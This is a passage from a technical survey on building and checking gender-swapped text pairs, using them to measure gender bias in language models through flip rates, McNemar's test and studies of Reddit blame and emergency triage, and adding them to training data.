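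On the similarity scale, 4 means the copy removes the reference and changes nothing else. A 3 allows a similar or neutral substitute, such as "Christian" for "Muslim", and trivial rewording. A 2 covers an unnecessary addition or deletion, or an edit that changes the meaning. A 1 means major unnecessary changes, and a 0 means the texts are unrelated.

This scale needs adjusting for gender pairs. Replacing "she" with "he" is a substitution, so a perfect swap can score at most 3, the same as a copy with some rewording. A tester should reserve the top score for swaps with no other edits. The question about the group could become "Do all references to this person have the target gender?", with "all", "some" and "none" as answers.

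The three raters began with two practice rounds of 50 to 100 examples. Two people rated each copy, and if they disagreed, the third rated it without seeing their scores. The team counted a majority of "unsure" as "no". All three raters were white citizens of Western countries, which they acknowledge may have affected their view of which substitutes are neutral.

Separate questions show where each method fails. These are the results for comments about Islam:

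| Method | Fluent and consistent | No reference left | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 99.5% |
| Substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 88.8% |
| Prompted model | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% |

Most of deletion's failures are disfluent sentences, while most of the prompted model's failures still contain the reference. A fluency filter would therefore help with deletion but do little for the prompted model.

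In Qian and colleagues' audit of human-written pairs, the experts instead tagged specific faults. Combining the published figures with the agreement rates gives the share of pairs that both experts tagged:

| Fault | At least one expert | Both experts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a fact about the real world | 44.7% | 18.7% |
| Incomplete or incorrect rewrite | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| Word wrongly marked as revealing gender, race or age | 18.7% | 6.7% |
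| Typing error or unnatural wording | 18.0% | 5.3% |
| Left unchanged by mistake | 3.7% | 0.3% |

Many of the faults are harmless for training. The share of rewrites counted as incorrect is 26% if one expert's objection is enough and 10% if both experts have to object, so an audit should state which rule it used.

### What benchmarks of text editing add

*CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 2,377 short scenarios. Each scenario comes with a hypothetical change and lists of the facts that should change and those that should stay the same. GPT-5.4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which all now have successors, met every criterion in 52% to 56% of cases.

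The models were especially prone to changing facts that the edit should not affect. In one scenario, a surgeon sees a broken femur on a scan and schedules an operation. When asked what would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy, Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture. A gender-editing model that makes this error might change a patient's gender and then adjust the symptoms to fit.

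*CoBe* scores don't predict how well these models swap gender. Its scenarios are about other subjects, and its prompts ask for a rewrite based on what would have happened, with no instructions about what to keep. *CoBe* also requires the consequences of a change to appear in the text, as in Kusner and colleagues' causal definition. A textual gender counterfactual has to keep Anna's career break when she becomes Adam, so an editor that did well on *CoBe* could still make the wrong change.

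The scoring method is more useful here than the scores. TimeTravel, an older benchmark of story rewriting, used BLEU to compare each answer with a single correct one. Raghavan and colleagues argue that such measures rarely match human judgements of validity, so they had Claude Opus 4.7 check each criterion separately. For gender pairs, the criteria could include whether the chosen person has the new gender and whether their job, their degree and the other people's genders stay the same.

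Three people also judged 100 of the answers. The majority accepted 67 and the model accepted 48, including only two that the majority had rejected. The model therefore rejected 21 copies that the majority considered good, but for test pairs this matters less than keeping bad ones. Its rejection rates still need to be compared by direction of swap, as with a fluency filter. The three people agreed unanimously on only 65 of the 100 answers, so some of the disagreement comes from hard cases.

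### How bad pairs distort a flip rate

Let e be the share of invalid pairs in a test set, v the flip rate of the valid pairs and w the flip rate of the invalid ones. The tester observes

observed flip rate = (1 − e) · v + e · w

Suppose 10% of the pairs are invalid and flip 40% of the time, while valid pairs flip 3% of the time. The observed flip rate is then 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.7%, more than twice the true rate of 3%, and the invalid pairs account for about 60% of all flips.

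Invalid pairs can also hide bias. If they are copies in which the gender never changed, they will rarely flip, and with w = 0 the observed rate drops to 2.7%. Fryer and colleagues compared toxicity scores only for copies that their raters had approved, because poor copies can make the change in score too large or too small.

Comparing two systems on the same pairs doesn't remove the problem. If a second system flips on 4% of valid pairs but only 10% of invalid ones, its observed rate is 4.6%, so it looks less biased than the first system even though it is more biased.

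Reading the flipped pairs is a much better way to estimate v than solving the formula, because the formula's result depends heavily on e. With an observed rate of 6.7% and w = 40%, the formula gives a v of 4.9% if e is 5%, and 0.8% if e is 15%. In a set of 10,000 pairs with the original figures, 670 flip, and checkers would find that 270 of these are valid. Dividing 270 by the number of valid pairs gives 2.8% if e is 5% and 3.2% if e is 15%, so a rough estimate of e is enough. The checkers should also read some unflipped pairs, without knowing which are which, so that they don't judge the flipped ones more harshly.

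### How many pairs to inspect

To estimate e, a person inspects a random sample of the final set, after all filters. For a margin of error of m at 95% confidence, the sample size is about

n = 1.96² · e(1 − e) / m²

If the error rate e is around 10%, estimating it to within three percentage points requires 385 pairs, and estimating it to within one point requires 3,458. Qian and colleagues audited 300 pairs and found that 25.7% of the rewrites were incorrect, with a margin of error of about five points.

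Often it is enough to show that e is below some limit. If a sample of n pairs contains no bad ones, one can be 95% confident that e is below the limit L when (1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Finding a bad pair or two means that the sample has to be larger:

| To show that e is below | No bad pairs found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
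| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team should set the sample size and the number of bad pairs allowed before checking begins. Adding pairs to the sample until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

The limit on e, the share of invalid pairs, depends on how much distortion is acceptable. Invalid pairs shift the observed flip rate by e(w − v), where w is the flip rate among invalid pairs and v is the rate among valid ones. If w = 40% and v = 3%, e must be below 2.7% to keep the shift under one percentage point. Establishing this with 95% confidence requires a random sample of 110 pairs with no invalid ones.

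The rate of bad pairs, e, can be low overall but high in part of the set, such as long texts or swaps from men to women. Inspecting 59 pairs from each group and finding no bad ones would show, with 95% confidence for each group, that its e is below 5%.

Strict filters lower e, but they also change which texts remain. Substitution succeeded on 98.5% of the comments that Fryer and colleagues could fix by deletion alone, compared with 84.5% of all the comments, so the first group was easier. A filter that keeps mostly easy texts will produce clean pairs that don't represent the original collection. It also gives a method an unfair advantage over one whose output wasn't filtered, as *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* warns. Published results should therefore include the number of rejected copies alongside the error rate.

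## Measuring bias with generated pairs

A tester runs both texts of each checked pair through the system and counts the pairs whose outputs differ. Working out how many of those differences are due to gender is harder, because language models can give different answers to the same text.

### Flip rate, score difference and McNemar's test

Suppose a model decides which job applicants to invite for an interview, and a tester has n pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model invites only the man, and c the number in which it invites only the woman. Then

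flip rate = (b + c) / n

net difference = (b − c) / n

The flip rate counts every changed decision, whichever gender it favours. The net difference is how much more often the model invites men than women.

Some systems output a score, such as the probability that an applicant is suitable. For these, the signed score difference is

d = (1/n) · Σ (f(wᵢ) − f(mᵢ))

where f is the score, and wᵢ and mᵢ are the versions of application i about a woman and a man. It picks up changes that are too small to alter a decision. With a cut-off of 0.5, a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 isn't a flip, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 is. Differences in opposite directions cancel out, so it helps to report their average size as well, ignoring the sign.

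McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. It uses only the pairs that flip, since the others favour neither gender. If gender makes no difference, each flip is as likely to favour the man as the woman, like the toss of a coin. The statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and in that case it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. (With fewer than about 25 flips, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.) Here are the results of two invented systems on 1,000 pairs:

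| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision for both | 930 | 930 |
| Only the man invited (b) | 50 | 36 |
| Only the woman invited (c) | 20 | 34 |
| Flip rate | 7% | 7% |
| Net difference | 3 points | 0.2 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 12.9 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance | 0.0003 | 0.81 |

The flip rates are identical, but only System A shows a preference for men. System B may simply be erratic.

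The test assumes the pairs are independent, but a hundred pairs from one template are not, because a quirk in the template's wording can shift all their results in the same direction.

### The fairscore

Qian and colleagues use their rewriter, the perturber, to measure bias as well as to produce training data. Their fairscore is a flip rate. For a classifier f and a test set X, it is

fairscore = |{x ∈ X : f(x) ≠ f(x̃)}| / |X|

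where x̃ is the perturber's rewrite of x. Only texts that mention someone's gender, race or age count. The table shows the scores for RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning on each task and after fine-tuning on rewritten data.

| Task | Ordinary data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 6.93% | 3.78% |
| Is the film review positive? | 2.55% | 1.02% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 7.60% | 3.22% |
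| Does one sentence follow from another? | 4.03% | 6.45% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 2.17% | 1.67% |
| Average | 4.66% | 3.23% |

The average falls by almost a third, although one task gets worse. Some of these changes probably come from very few texts. The percentages for film reviews would fit a drop from five flips to two in a test set of 196, and those for the task that got worse would fit a rise from five flips to eight out of 124.

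The 4.66% combines flips caused by changes to gender, race and age, so it isn't a flip rate for gender alone. It also doesn't show who benefits from the flips. Qian and colleagues point out that a simple difference treats harm to a majority and harm to a minority alike.

Another problem is that the same perturber changed both the training data and the test data. It tends to make other edits too, such as correcting spelling, and a model trained on its output may learn to ignore them. This could account for part of the drop to 3.23%. Testing the same models on pairs written by people, or by a different generator, would show how much.

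### Blame in 11,270 Reddit conflicts

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether language models blame men and women equally, and whose gender affects the judgment. They selected 11,270 Reddit posts that describe a conflict with exactly one other person and state both people's genders. At least 70% of Reddit users' judgments on each post had to agree on who was at fault. GPT-4o then produced four versions of each post, one for each combination of the two people's genders.

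Three crowd workers read each of 100 rewritten posts. Their ratings averaged 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.4 for coherence, and they found contradictions in about 3% of the posts. The other party always had the intended gender, and the narrator had it in 92% of cases. These gender figures come from only 50 rewrites, so the true rate for narrators could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Posts that don't show the narrator's gender will make its effect look smaller than it is.

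Four models classified whether the narrator of each post was at fault. Each post allows four comparisons in which only one person's gender changes. A change in verdict favours women if switching the narrator to a woman changes it to "not at fault", or if switching the other party to a woman changes it to "at fault".

| Model | Flip rate | Flips favouring women | When the narrator's gender changes | When the other party's gender changes |
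|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 62% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 6.3% | 64% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 53% | 73% |

All four models favour women, and the other party's gender affects the verdict more than the gender of the person being judged. GPT-5 mini blamed a male narrator in 14% of posts when the other party was a man and 23% when it was a woman. Sharma and colleagues report this effect as a 9.2-fold increase in the odds of blame, whereas the two percentages give a 1.8-fold increase. Their figure is much larger because their regression compares versions of the same post, and most posts are far from borderline.

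In one post, a narrator refuses to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models' verdicts put him not at fault when the partner was a boyfriend, but three put him at fault when the partner was a girlfriend. Because this swap also turns a same-sex couple into a mixed-sex one, Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts with no romantic relationship between the two people. The other party's gender still mattered in all four models, though it multiplied the odds of blame by only about 2 to 4, compared with 2.7 to 9.2 for the full set. The effect of the narrator's gender remained significant in three models. The make-up of couples may therefore explain some, but not all, of the result.

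The researchers also had the models rate the other party on scales from 1 to 10. Women received slightly higher ratings than men for sympathy, harm suffered and reasonableness, and lower ratings for responsibility. In most models, larger shifts in sympathy and reasonableness were associated with changed verdicts. However, the same model produced both the ratings and the verdicts, so this doesn't show that sympathy caused the blame.

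### Flips that happen without any change

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may reach a different verdict when it reads the same post again. Sharma and colleagues measured this by collecting five verdicts for each version of 150 posts and calculating how often a verdict matched the majority. If each of two runs matches the majority with probability p, they disagree when one matches and the other doesn't, which has the probability

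p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.93, this is about 13%. The table applies the formula to all four models.

| Model | Agreement with the majority | Expected disagreement between two runs | Flip rate after a gender change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98–0.99 | 2–4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 0.94–0.96 | 8–11% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.90–0.93 | 13–18% | 10.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.92–0.94 | 11–15% | 19.1% |

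For GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, changing the gender produced no more flips than one would expect from running the same text twice.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that p is the same for every post. But a model may give consistent verdicts on most posts and vary on only a few, which lowers the expected disagreement. The majority also includes the run being compared with it, which makes agreement look higher than it is. With five yes-or-no verdicts per text, counting the splits avoids both assumptions. A four-to-one split lowers agreement by 0.2 and means that 40% of the possible pairs of runs disagree. A three-to-two split lowers it by 0.4, with 60% of pairs disagreeing. An average agreement of 0.93 therefore means that between 10.5% and 14% of pairs disagree. GPT-5 mini's flip rate of 10.7% is near the bottom of that range, so the conclusion still holds, provided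 the 150 posts are typical.

The direction of the flips is much stronger evidence of bias than their number. Random variation should produce about as many flips favouring women as favouring men, but of GPT-5 mini's 4,828 flips, 3,502 favoured women and 1,326 favoured men.

These flips aren't all independent. The four comparisons for each post form a circle, from two men to a man and a woman, to two women, to a woman and a man, and back to two men. A verdict that changes along the circle has to change back, so a post with any flips has two or four, and the 4,828 flips came from only 2,300 posts. But even with 2,300 independent flips, chance would rarely move the share more than two points from 50%, and the actual share was 73%. The result also holds in each comparison separately, where no post counts twice.

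Random flips cancel out in the net difference but lower the share of flips that favour women. Qwen-32B has one of the lowest shares, 64%, yet the largest net difference, 5.2 percentage points. Comparing models by share alone would make Qwen-32B look less biased than Llama-3.1-70B, whose net difference is 2.4 points.

Flips in a consistent direction don't prove that the gender words caused them. If GPT-4o described women more gently when it rewrote the posts, the flips would also go mostly in one direction, so errors in the pairs matter even when random variation doesn't.

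Gourabathina and colleagues reduced the random part of the disagreement by running every model three times on each medical text and using the majority answer. If p = 0.93 for every text, this lowers the expected disagreement from 13% to about 3%. The reduction is smaller when most of the disagreement comes from texts on which the model's answers are split almost evenly.

### Urgency ratings in an emergency department

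The emergency cases in *EQUITRIAGE* (May 2026) come from the records of a Boston hospital. Five models rated each case from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), a scale that leaves more room for flips than a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers removed 4,577 obstetric visits before drawing their sample, and they left 22 sex-linked cases unpaired.

To measure direction, the audit divides the number of flips in which the woman's version is rated less urgent by the number in which the man's is. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and 2 means that the woman's version is rated less urgent twice as often as the man's.

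The audit also ran every pair without the line that gives the patient's name, age and gender, and with any remaining pronouns changed to "they", to see whether this would reduce bias. This run can also be used to check for noise, because the two texts in a pair differed only in name and gender. They should now be identical, so any flips must come from the model's instability.

| Model | Flip rate, gender and name swapped | Flip rate, details removed | Ratio, gender and name swapped | Ratio, details removed |
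|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

All five flip rates exceed 5%, the limit the researchers set in advance for random variation, so they conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender. But three of the models flip about as often or more often when the two texts should be the same, so their flip rates are not evidence of sensitivity to gender. The researchers ran an ordinary repeat test only on Gemini-3-Flash, and just 2 of 499 answers changed. The noise estimates in the table are rough because removing the patient's age makes the task harder.

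DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate is the same with and without the gender information, but its ratio drops from 2.15 to 1.00 when that information is removed, so the flip rate alone would again miss the bias. The bias is clearest for chest pain, where 91 flips disadvantage the woman and 10 the man. Gemini-3-Flash has a weaker bias against women overall, with a ratio of 4.83 for chest pain. Its ratio without the gender information is 1.22, but this is based on so few flips that it is compatible with no preference. Nemotron-3-Super has by far the most flips, but they favour women only slightly.

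### Separating the name from the stated gender

For two models, *EQUITRIAGE* compared the full swap with copies in which only the stated gender or only the name changed.

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1: flip rate | DeepSeek-V3.1: ratio | Gemini-3-Flash: flip rate | Gemini-3-Flash: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
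| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

Stating a patient's gender is enough to bias DeepSeek-V3.1 against women, and adding a matching name strengthens the bias. Replacing one woman's name with another flips nearly as many answers but favours neither gender. This name-only test never gives a patient a name of the other gender, so it doesn't rule out a gender signal in names.

The results for Gemini-3-Flash are harder to trust. Changing one detail produced more flips than changing both. The researchers suggest that a name that fits the gender makes the model's answers more stable. A simpler explanation is that they ran the texts with one change on a different online service from the main test. The number of new outputs equals the number of changed texts, so the answers for the originals apparently came from the first service. Differences between the services could then account for many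 of the flips, and for the similar flip rates in the last two rows. Running the originals again on the second service would show whether they do.

### When a different answer may be right

In medicine, a flip isn't necessarily a mistake, because some symptoms mean different things in women and men. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore had ten physicians judge whether patients could look after themselves, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Three physicians read each version of a case, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority's answer for the original version counted as correct.

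After the patient's gender was swapped or removed, the physicians' accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the three questions. The models' average drop ranged from 2.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 15.0 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, with GPT-4o at 3.4. Some models therefore lost far more accuracy than the physicians, but others were close to the physicians' range.

The researchers then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over gender and tone changes, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' stability is partly a result of this selection, which removed the cases where their majority answer changed. The models' losses are more informative, but they don't isolate the effect of gender.

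### Whether gender can change while all else stays the same

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) also raise a philosophical objection to the whole method. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, they argue that a person's sex can't be separated from everything else in the way that causal tests of discrimination require. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments. It arose overall because women more often applied to the competitive departments. A causal model of these admissions has one path directly from sex to admission and another through the choice of department. To measure the direct effect, a researcher changes sex in the model and holds the department fixed.

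This requires modularity, the assumption that one causal link can change while the others stay as they are. Sex must then be a trait that exists independently of its social consequences and causes them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed consequences are part of what it means to be a woman in a society. Without them, only a bodily feature is left, and treating people differently because of it would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinct wrong. They see the same error in most interpretations of audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications under different names. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, likewise warns that counterfactuals about gender or race can depend on an incoherent theory of what those categories are.

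The objection applies to text pairs too. Adam's application contains the same career break as Anna's, but an employer may read a father's career break differently from a mother's, so a tester who keeps the wording the same may still change its social meaning.

The usual reply is that a pair tests only how a model responds to gender cues in a text. A tester can always replace "she" with "he" and leave the other words alone, and a text-only model receives nothing but the words. How its output responds to that replacement is therefore a well-defined question, whatever gender is, and answering it doesn't require imagining a world in which Anna is a man.

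Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, discuss similar replies about race. Some philosophers and social scientists hold that perceptions or signals of race cause discrimination, and that race itself does not. Mossé and colleagues want to keep race itself as a cause. They compare it to the colour red in the case of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, both crimson and red cause the peck, because being crimson is one way of being red. Similarly, a person's race consists of lower-level features, and changing it means changing some of them. The researcher has to specify which features count, and others can dispute the choice.

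The editing instructions determine what changes between the two texts in a gender pair. They usually cover pronouns, names and family words but not occupations or career breaks. Someone who considers career breaks part of women's position at work can object to leaving them unchanged and build pairs that change them too.

In the simplest version of the theory, different ways of making the same high-level change must also have the same effect, just as crimson and scarlet have the same effect on the bird. The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 don't fit this well, since changing the stated gender gives a ratio of 1.57 and changing the name as well gives 2.15. A report on such a test should therefore list the cues that changed instead of giving one figure for "gender".

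Another option is to drop modularity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and change whatever else would have had to be different for the person's gender to be different. In Anna's application, this might remove the career break. The result would be closer to the causal fairness of Kusner and colleagues but no longer a minimal edit.

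### What a low flip rate does not show

Flip rates need to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that gives every text the same answer has a flip rate of zero. DeepSeek-R1-Distill cleared the narrator in 96% of the Reddit verdicts, which left little room for flips. In *EQUITRIAGE*, asking Gemini-3-Flash to reason step by step made it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Its flip rate stayed at about 12% and its ratio improved to 1.00, even though its ratings had become useless.

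The measured bias also depends on which texts are tested, because gender is most likely to change a close decision. Sharma and colleagues left out the posts on which Reddit users disagreed most, and among the remaining posts, those that flipped had slightly less agreement than the rest. Their flip rates might well have been higher on more contested posts. A low average can also hide a strong effect in one group, as with chest pain.

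Group-based and pair-based measures of bias can disagree. Among patients whom DeepSeek-V3.1 rated as equally urgent, the hospital had admitted women and men at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other. The model looks fair by that measure, but in the pairs it rated the woman as less urgent more often than the man. Conversely, a screening model that marks down every career break can look fair in pairs but unfair across groups.

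Qian and colleagues worry that developers will use such scores for "fairwashing", declaring a model safe because it passes a simple but incomplete test. These audits included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so even the flip rates they measured can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

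## Adding generated pairs to training data

Gender pairs in a test set show how a system treats men and women, and developers add similar pairs to training data to make that treatment more equal. They can add them during pretraining, when a model learns language from a huge collection of text; during fine-tuning, when it learns a task; or during distillation, when a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They also have to decide how many texts to change and whether to keep the originals.

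### How many texts to change

Adding a copy of every text balances the genders but doubles the amount of data. Replacing originals keeps the size the same, but the result depends on how many texts change. If a share q of the texts are about men and a program swaps a random share r of all texts, the new share about men is

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

When r = 1/2, the result is 1/2 for any q, which is why Hall Maudslay and colleagues' scheme of swapping half the documents works. If 90% of the texts are about men, swapping a quarter of all the texts leaves 70% about men, and swapping all of them leaves 10%, which reverses the imbalance.

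Training on the swapped copies alone has the same effect as swapping every example. Parihar and colleagues call this one-sided augmentation, while two-sided augmentation also keeps the originals. The one-sided kind may suit a model that has already learned the original imbalance, because the reversed data counteracts it, but too much could create the opposite bias.

The perturber's random choice of target genders leads to a different mix. If 100 texts each mention one person, 90 of them men and 10 women, Qian and colleagues' procedure changes each person to one of the two other genders at random. On average, this produces 5 men, 45 women and 50 people who are non-binary or of unstated gender. The shift in their real data was smaller because they changed only one person in each stretch of 256 tokens, and these stretches often mention several people.

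### Copying the labels

A generated copy normally keeps the label of its original, so the person's name and pronouns don't help a classifier trained on both versions predict the label. But the copied label can be wrong. Some labels depend on gender, as in medicine and under some definitions of hate speech. In tasks with two texts, such as a question and a passage, a name that changes in one text must also change in the other for the label to stay correct. Qian and colleagues therefore join the texts before rewriting them and separate them afterwards. An edit can also change more than gender. When Avitan and colleagues' method turns a paediatrician into someone certified by an academy of nurse practitioners, the copied label "physician" no longer fits.

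Copying labels also spreads any mistakes in them. If annotators too often marked harmless comments about women as toxic, a classifier trained on the copies learns to make the same mistake about men, which reduces the gender bias but adds errors.

Failed edits do less damage in gender-swapped data than in data where the label is supposed to flip, because a copy that comes back unchanged still has the right label and only adds a duplicate. Sen and colleagues trained detectors of sexism and hate speech on texts that people or models had edited to make them harmless, or in some cases hateful. They assumed that every edit had worked and gave each copy the opposite label. Polyjuice and Flan-T5, an open model from Google, often changed too little, so many of their copies had the wrong label and made poor training data. ChatGPT's edits came close to those written by people.

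### Pretraining on rewritten text

Qian and colleagues pretrained FairBERTa, which has the same design as RoBERTa, on text that the perturber had rewritten. They compared the two models using training collections of 16 GB and 160 GB. Pretraining took 500,000 steps on 256 GPUs.

They used three measures of bias. HolisticBias puts descriptions of people into template sentences and counts how often the model's probabilities differ significantly between two descriptions. WEAT and SEAT test whether a model associates groups of people with particular ideas, such as men with careers, and the table gives the share of tests with a significant result. CrowS-Pairs gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 is ideal, while lower scores are better on the other two measures.

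| Measure | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
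| WEAT and SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

FairBERTa scores better on all three measures, either for gender or overall, but the collection size that gives the larger improvement depends on the measure. On HolisticBias, the gender score falls by 16 points with the small collection and by only 5 with the large one. On the other two measures, the improvement is greater with the large collection. For age, HolisticBias and CrowS-Pairs give opposite results at both sizes.

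Some of these differences are probably noise. The gender percentages for CrowS-Pairs are consistent with a test of 262 pairs. If so, the drop from 52.3 to 51.9 comes from a single pair, and chance alone could move each score by about six points. The comparison at 160 GB is also less well controlled, because it uses the RoBERTa released by its original developers, while Qian and colleagues trained the other three models.

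Pretraining on rewritten text did not make the model less capable. After ordinary fine-tuning on six language tasks, FairBERTa averaged 83.3 when pretrained on the small collection and 84.7 when pretrained on the large one, compared with 83.3 and 84.3 for RoBERTa.

### Fine-tuning on rewritten text

Rewriting a task's training data takes far fewer resources than rewriting a pretraining collection. The table shows results for both models after fine-tuning on ordinary and on rewritten data. The flip rate, called the fairscore, covers changes to gender, race and age.

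| Model | Task score, ordinary data | Task score, rewritten data | Flip rate, ordinary data | Flip rate, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 83.3 | 82.4 | 4.75% | 4.08% |
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 83.3 | 82.4 | 4.25% | 3.39% |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 84.3 | 83.9 | 4.66% | 3.23% |
| FairBERTa, 160 GB | 84.7 | 84.1 | 3.57% | 3.19% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that rewriting both the pretraining and fine-tuning data works better than rewriting only one. That holds for the small pretraining collection, but with the large one the difference is only 3.23% against 3.19%. A team that can fine-tune on rewritten data would have gained almost nothing on this measure by also rewriting the 160 GB of pretraining text.

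They also describe accuracy as unharmed by fine-tuning on rewritten data, but the average score falls slightly for all four models, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The largest drop on any single task was 2.7 points, on a small dataset where results vary a lot between runs.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from ordinary text and from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next word. The student can pick up the teacher's bias along with its knowledge. Gupta and colleagues distilled GPT-2 into a model with half as many layers, using the loss

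Σₜ [ −log P_student(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + KL(P_student ‖ P_teacher) ]

The first term is small when the student predicts the actual next word xₜ. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

Adding gender-swapped texts changes the student model's training data, but the teacher model's probabilities remain biased. Gupta and colleagues therefore also adjusted those probabilities. They ran the teacher on both versions of a text, such as "She works as a" and "He works as a", took the higher of the two probabilities for each possible next word, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If "nurse" has a probability of 10% after "She works as a" and 2% after "He works as a", the method uses 10% for both before rescaling.

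They then had each student continue 10,195 sentence openings about professions. For each group of professions they counted the continuations with masculine words, m, and with feminine words, f, and calculated

balance = min(m/f, f/m)

which is 1 when the two are equally common. They also trained a classifier on top of each student to predict people's professions from biographies. Its true positive rate is the share of people in a profession whom it correctly assigns to that profession, and the last column gives the average gap in this rate between men and women.

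| Training of the student | Balance in generated text | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 0.49 | 40.9 | 0.100 |
| Adjusted teacher | 0.57 | 41.1 | 0.098 |
| Counterfactuals added | 0.75 | 40.9 | 0.104 |
| Both | 0.90 | 41.7 | 0.102 |

Together, the two changes nearly balance the generated text and barely raise perplexity. For GPT-2, which needed no shrinking, plain fine-tuning on originals and counterfactuals worked just as well, with a balance of 0.90.

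None of this helped the classifier, probably because Gupta and colleagues trained it on unaltered biographies, in which men and women still had different professions, and kept the language model's weights fixed. The classifier could therefore relearn the link between gender and profession from the biographies. Deleting words such as "he", "she" and "Mrs." from them cut the gap to 0.066 without lowering accuracy. Changing the data a classifier learns its task from therefore seems a more promising way to make it fairer than changing the language model's training data.

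### Whether better copies reduce bias more

Tokpo and Calders tested this with FairFlow by adding its generated counterfactuals to the task's training data. They sorted biographies into mostly male and mostly female professions and deliberately unbalanced the training set so that women were only 12% of the people in one class. In the task of detecting toxic online comments, 77% of the toxic training comments were about women. The test sets had equal numbers of men and women in each class.

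| Copies added to the training data | Biographies: gap in true positive rate | Biographies: accuracy | Comments: gap in true positive rate | Comments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 91.2% | 0.120 | 88.5% |
| Word list | 0.055 | 92.5% | 0.010 | 90.3% |
| Rewriter trained on uncorrected word-list output | 0.051 | 92.6% | 0.025 | 90.6% |
| Rewriter trained on corrected output | 0.044 | 93.0% | 0.005 | 90.8% |
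| Fully automatic FairFlow | 0.057 | 92.8% | 0.040 | 90.0% |

On biographies, the word list removes more than half of the gap. The corrected rewriter removes slightly more. The fully automatic version produced the most fluent biographies but does no better than the word list, while the rewriter trained on uncorrected output produced the least fluent copies but had the second-largest reduction in the gap. With about 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the relevant class of the test set, chance could shift each gap by about 0.02. The order of the four methods could therefore easily change in another test, but their advantage over no augmentation is much too large to be due to chance.

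Accuracy rises because the test set is balanced. A classifier that relies on gender does well on the lopsided training data but makes more mistakes when equal numbers of men and women have each kind of job. On real data with the original imbalance, accuracy might not rise.

In a third task, predicting which group of European states a human rights case was against, the gap was zero before augmentation, so there was nothing to correct. Some of the augmented classifiers had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03, which may be noise in a test of about 1,000 cases.

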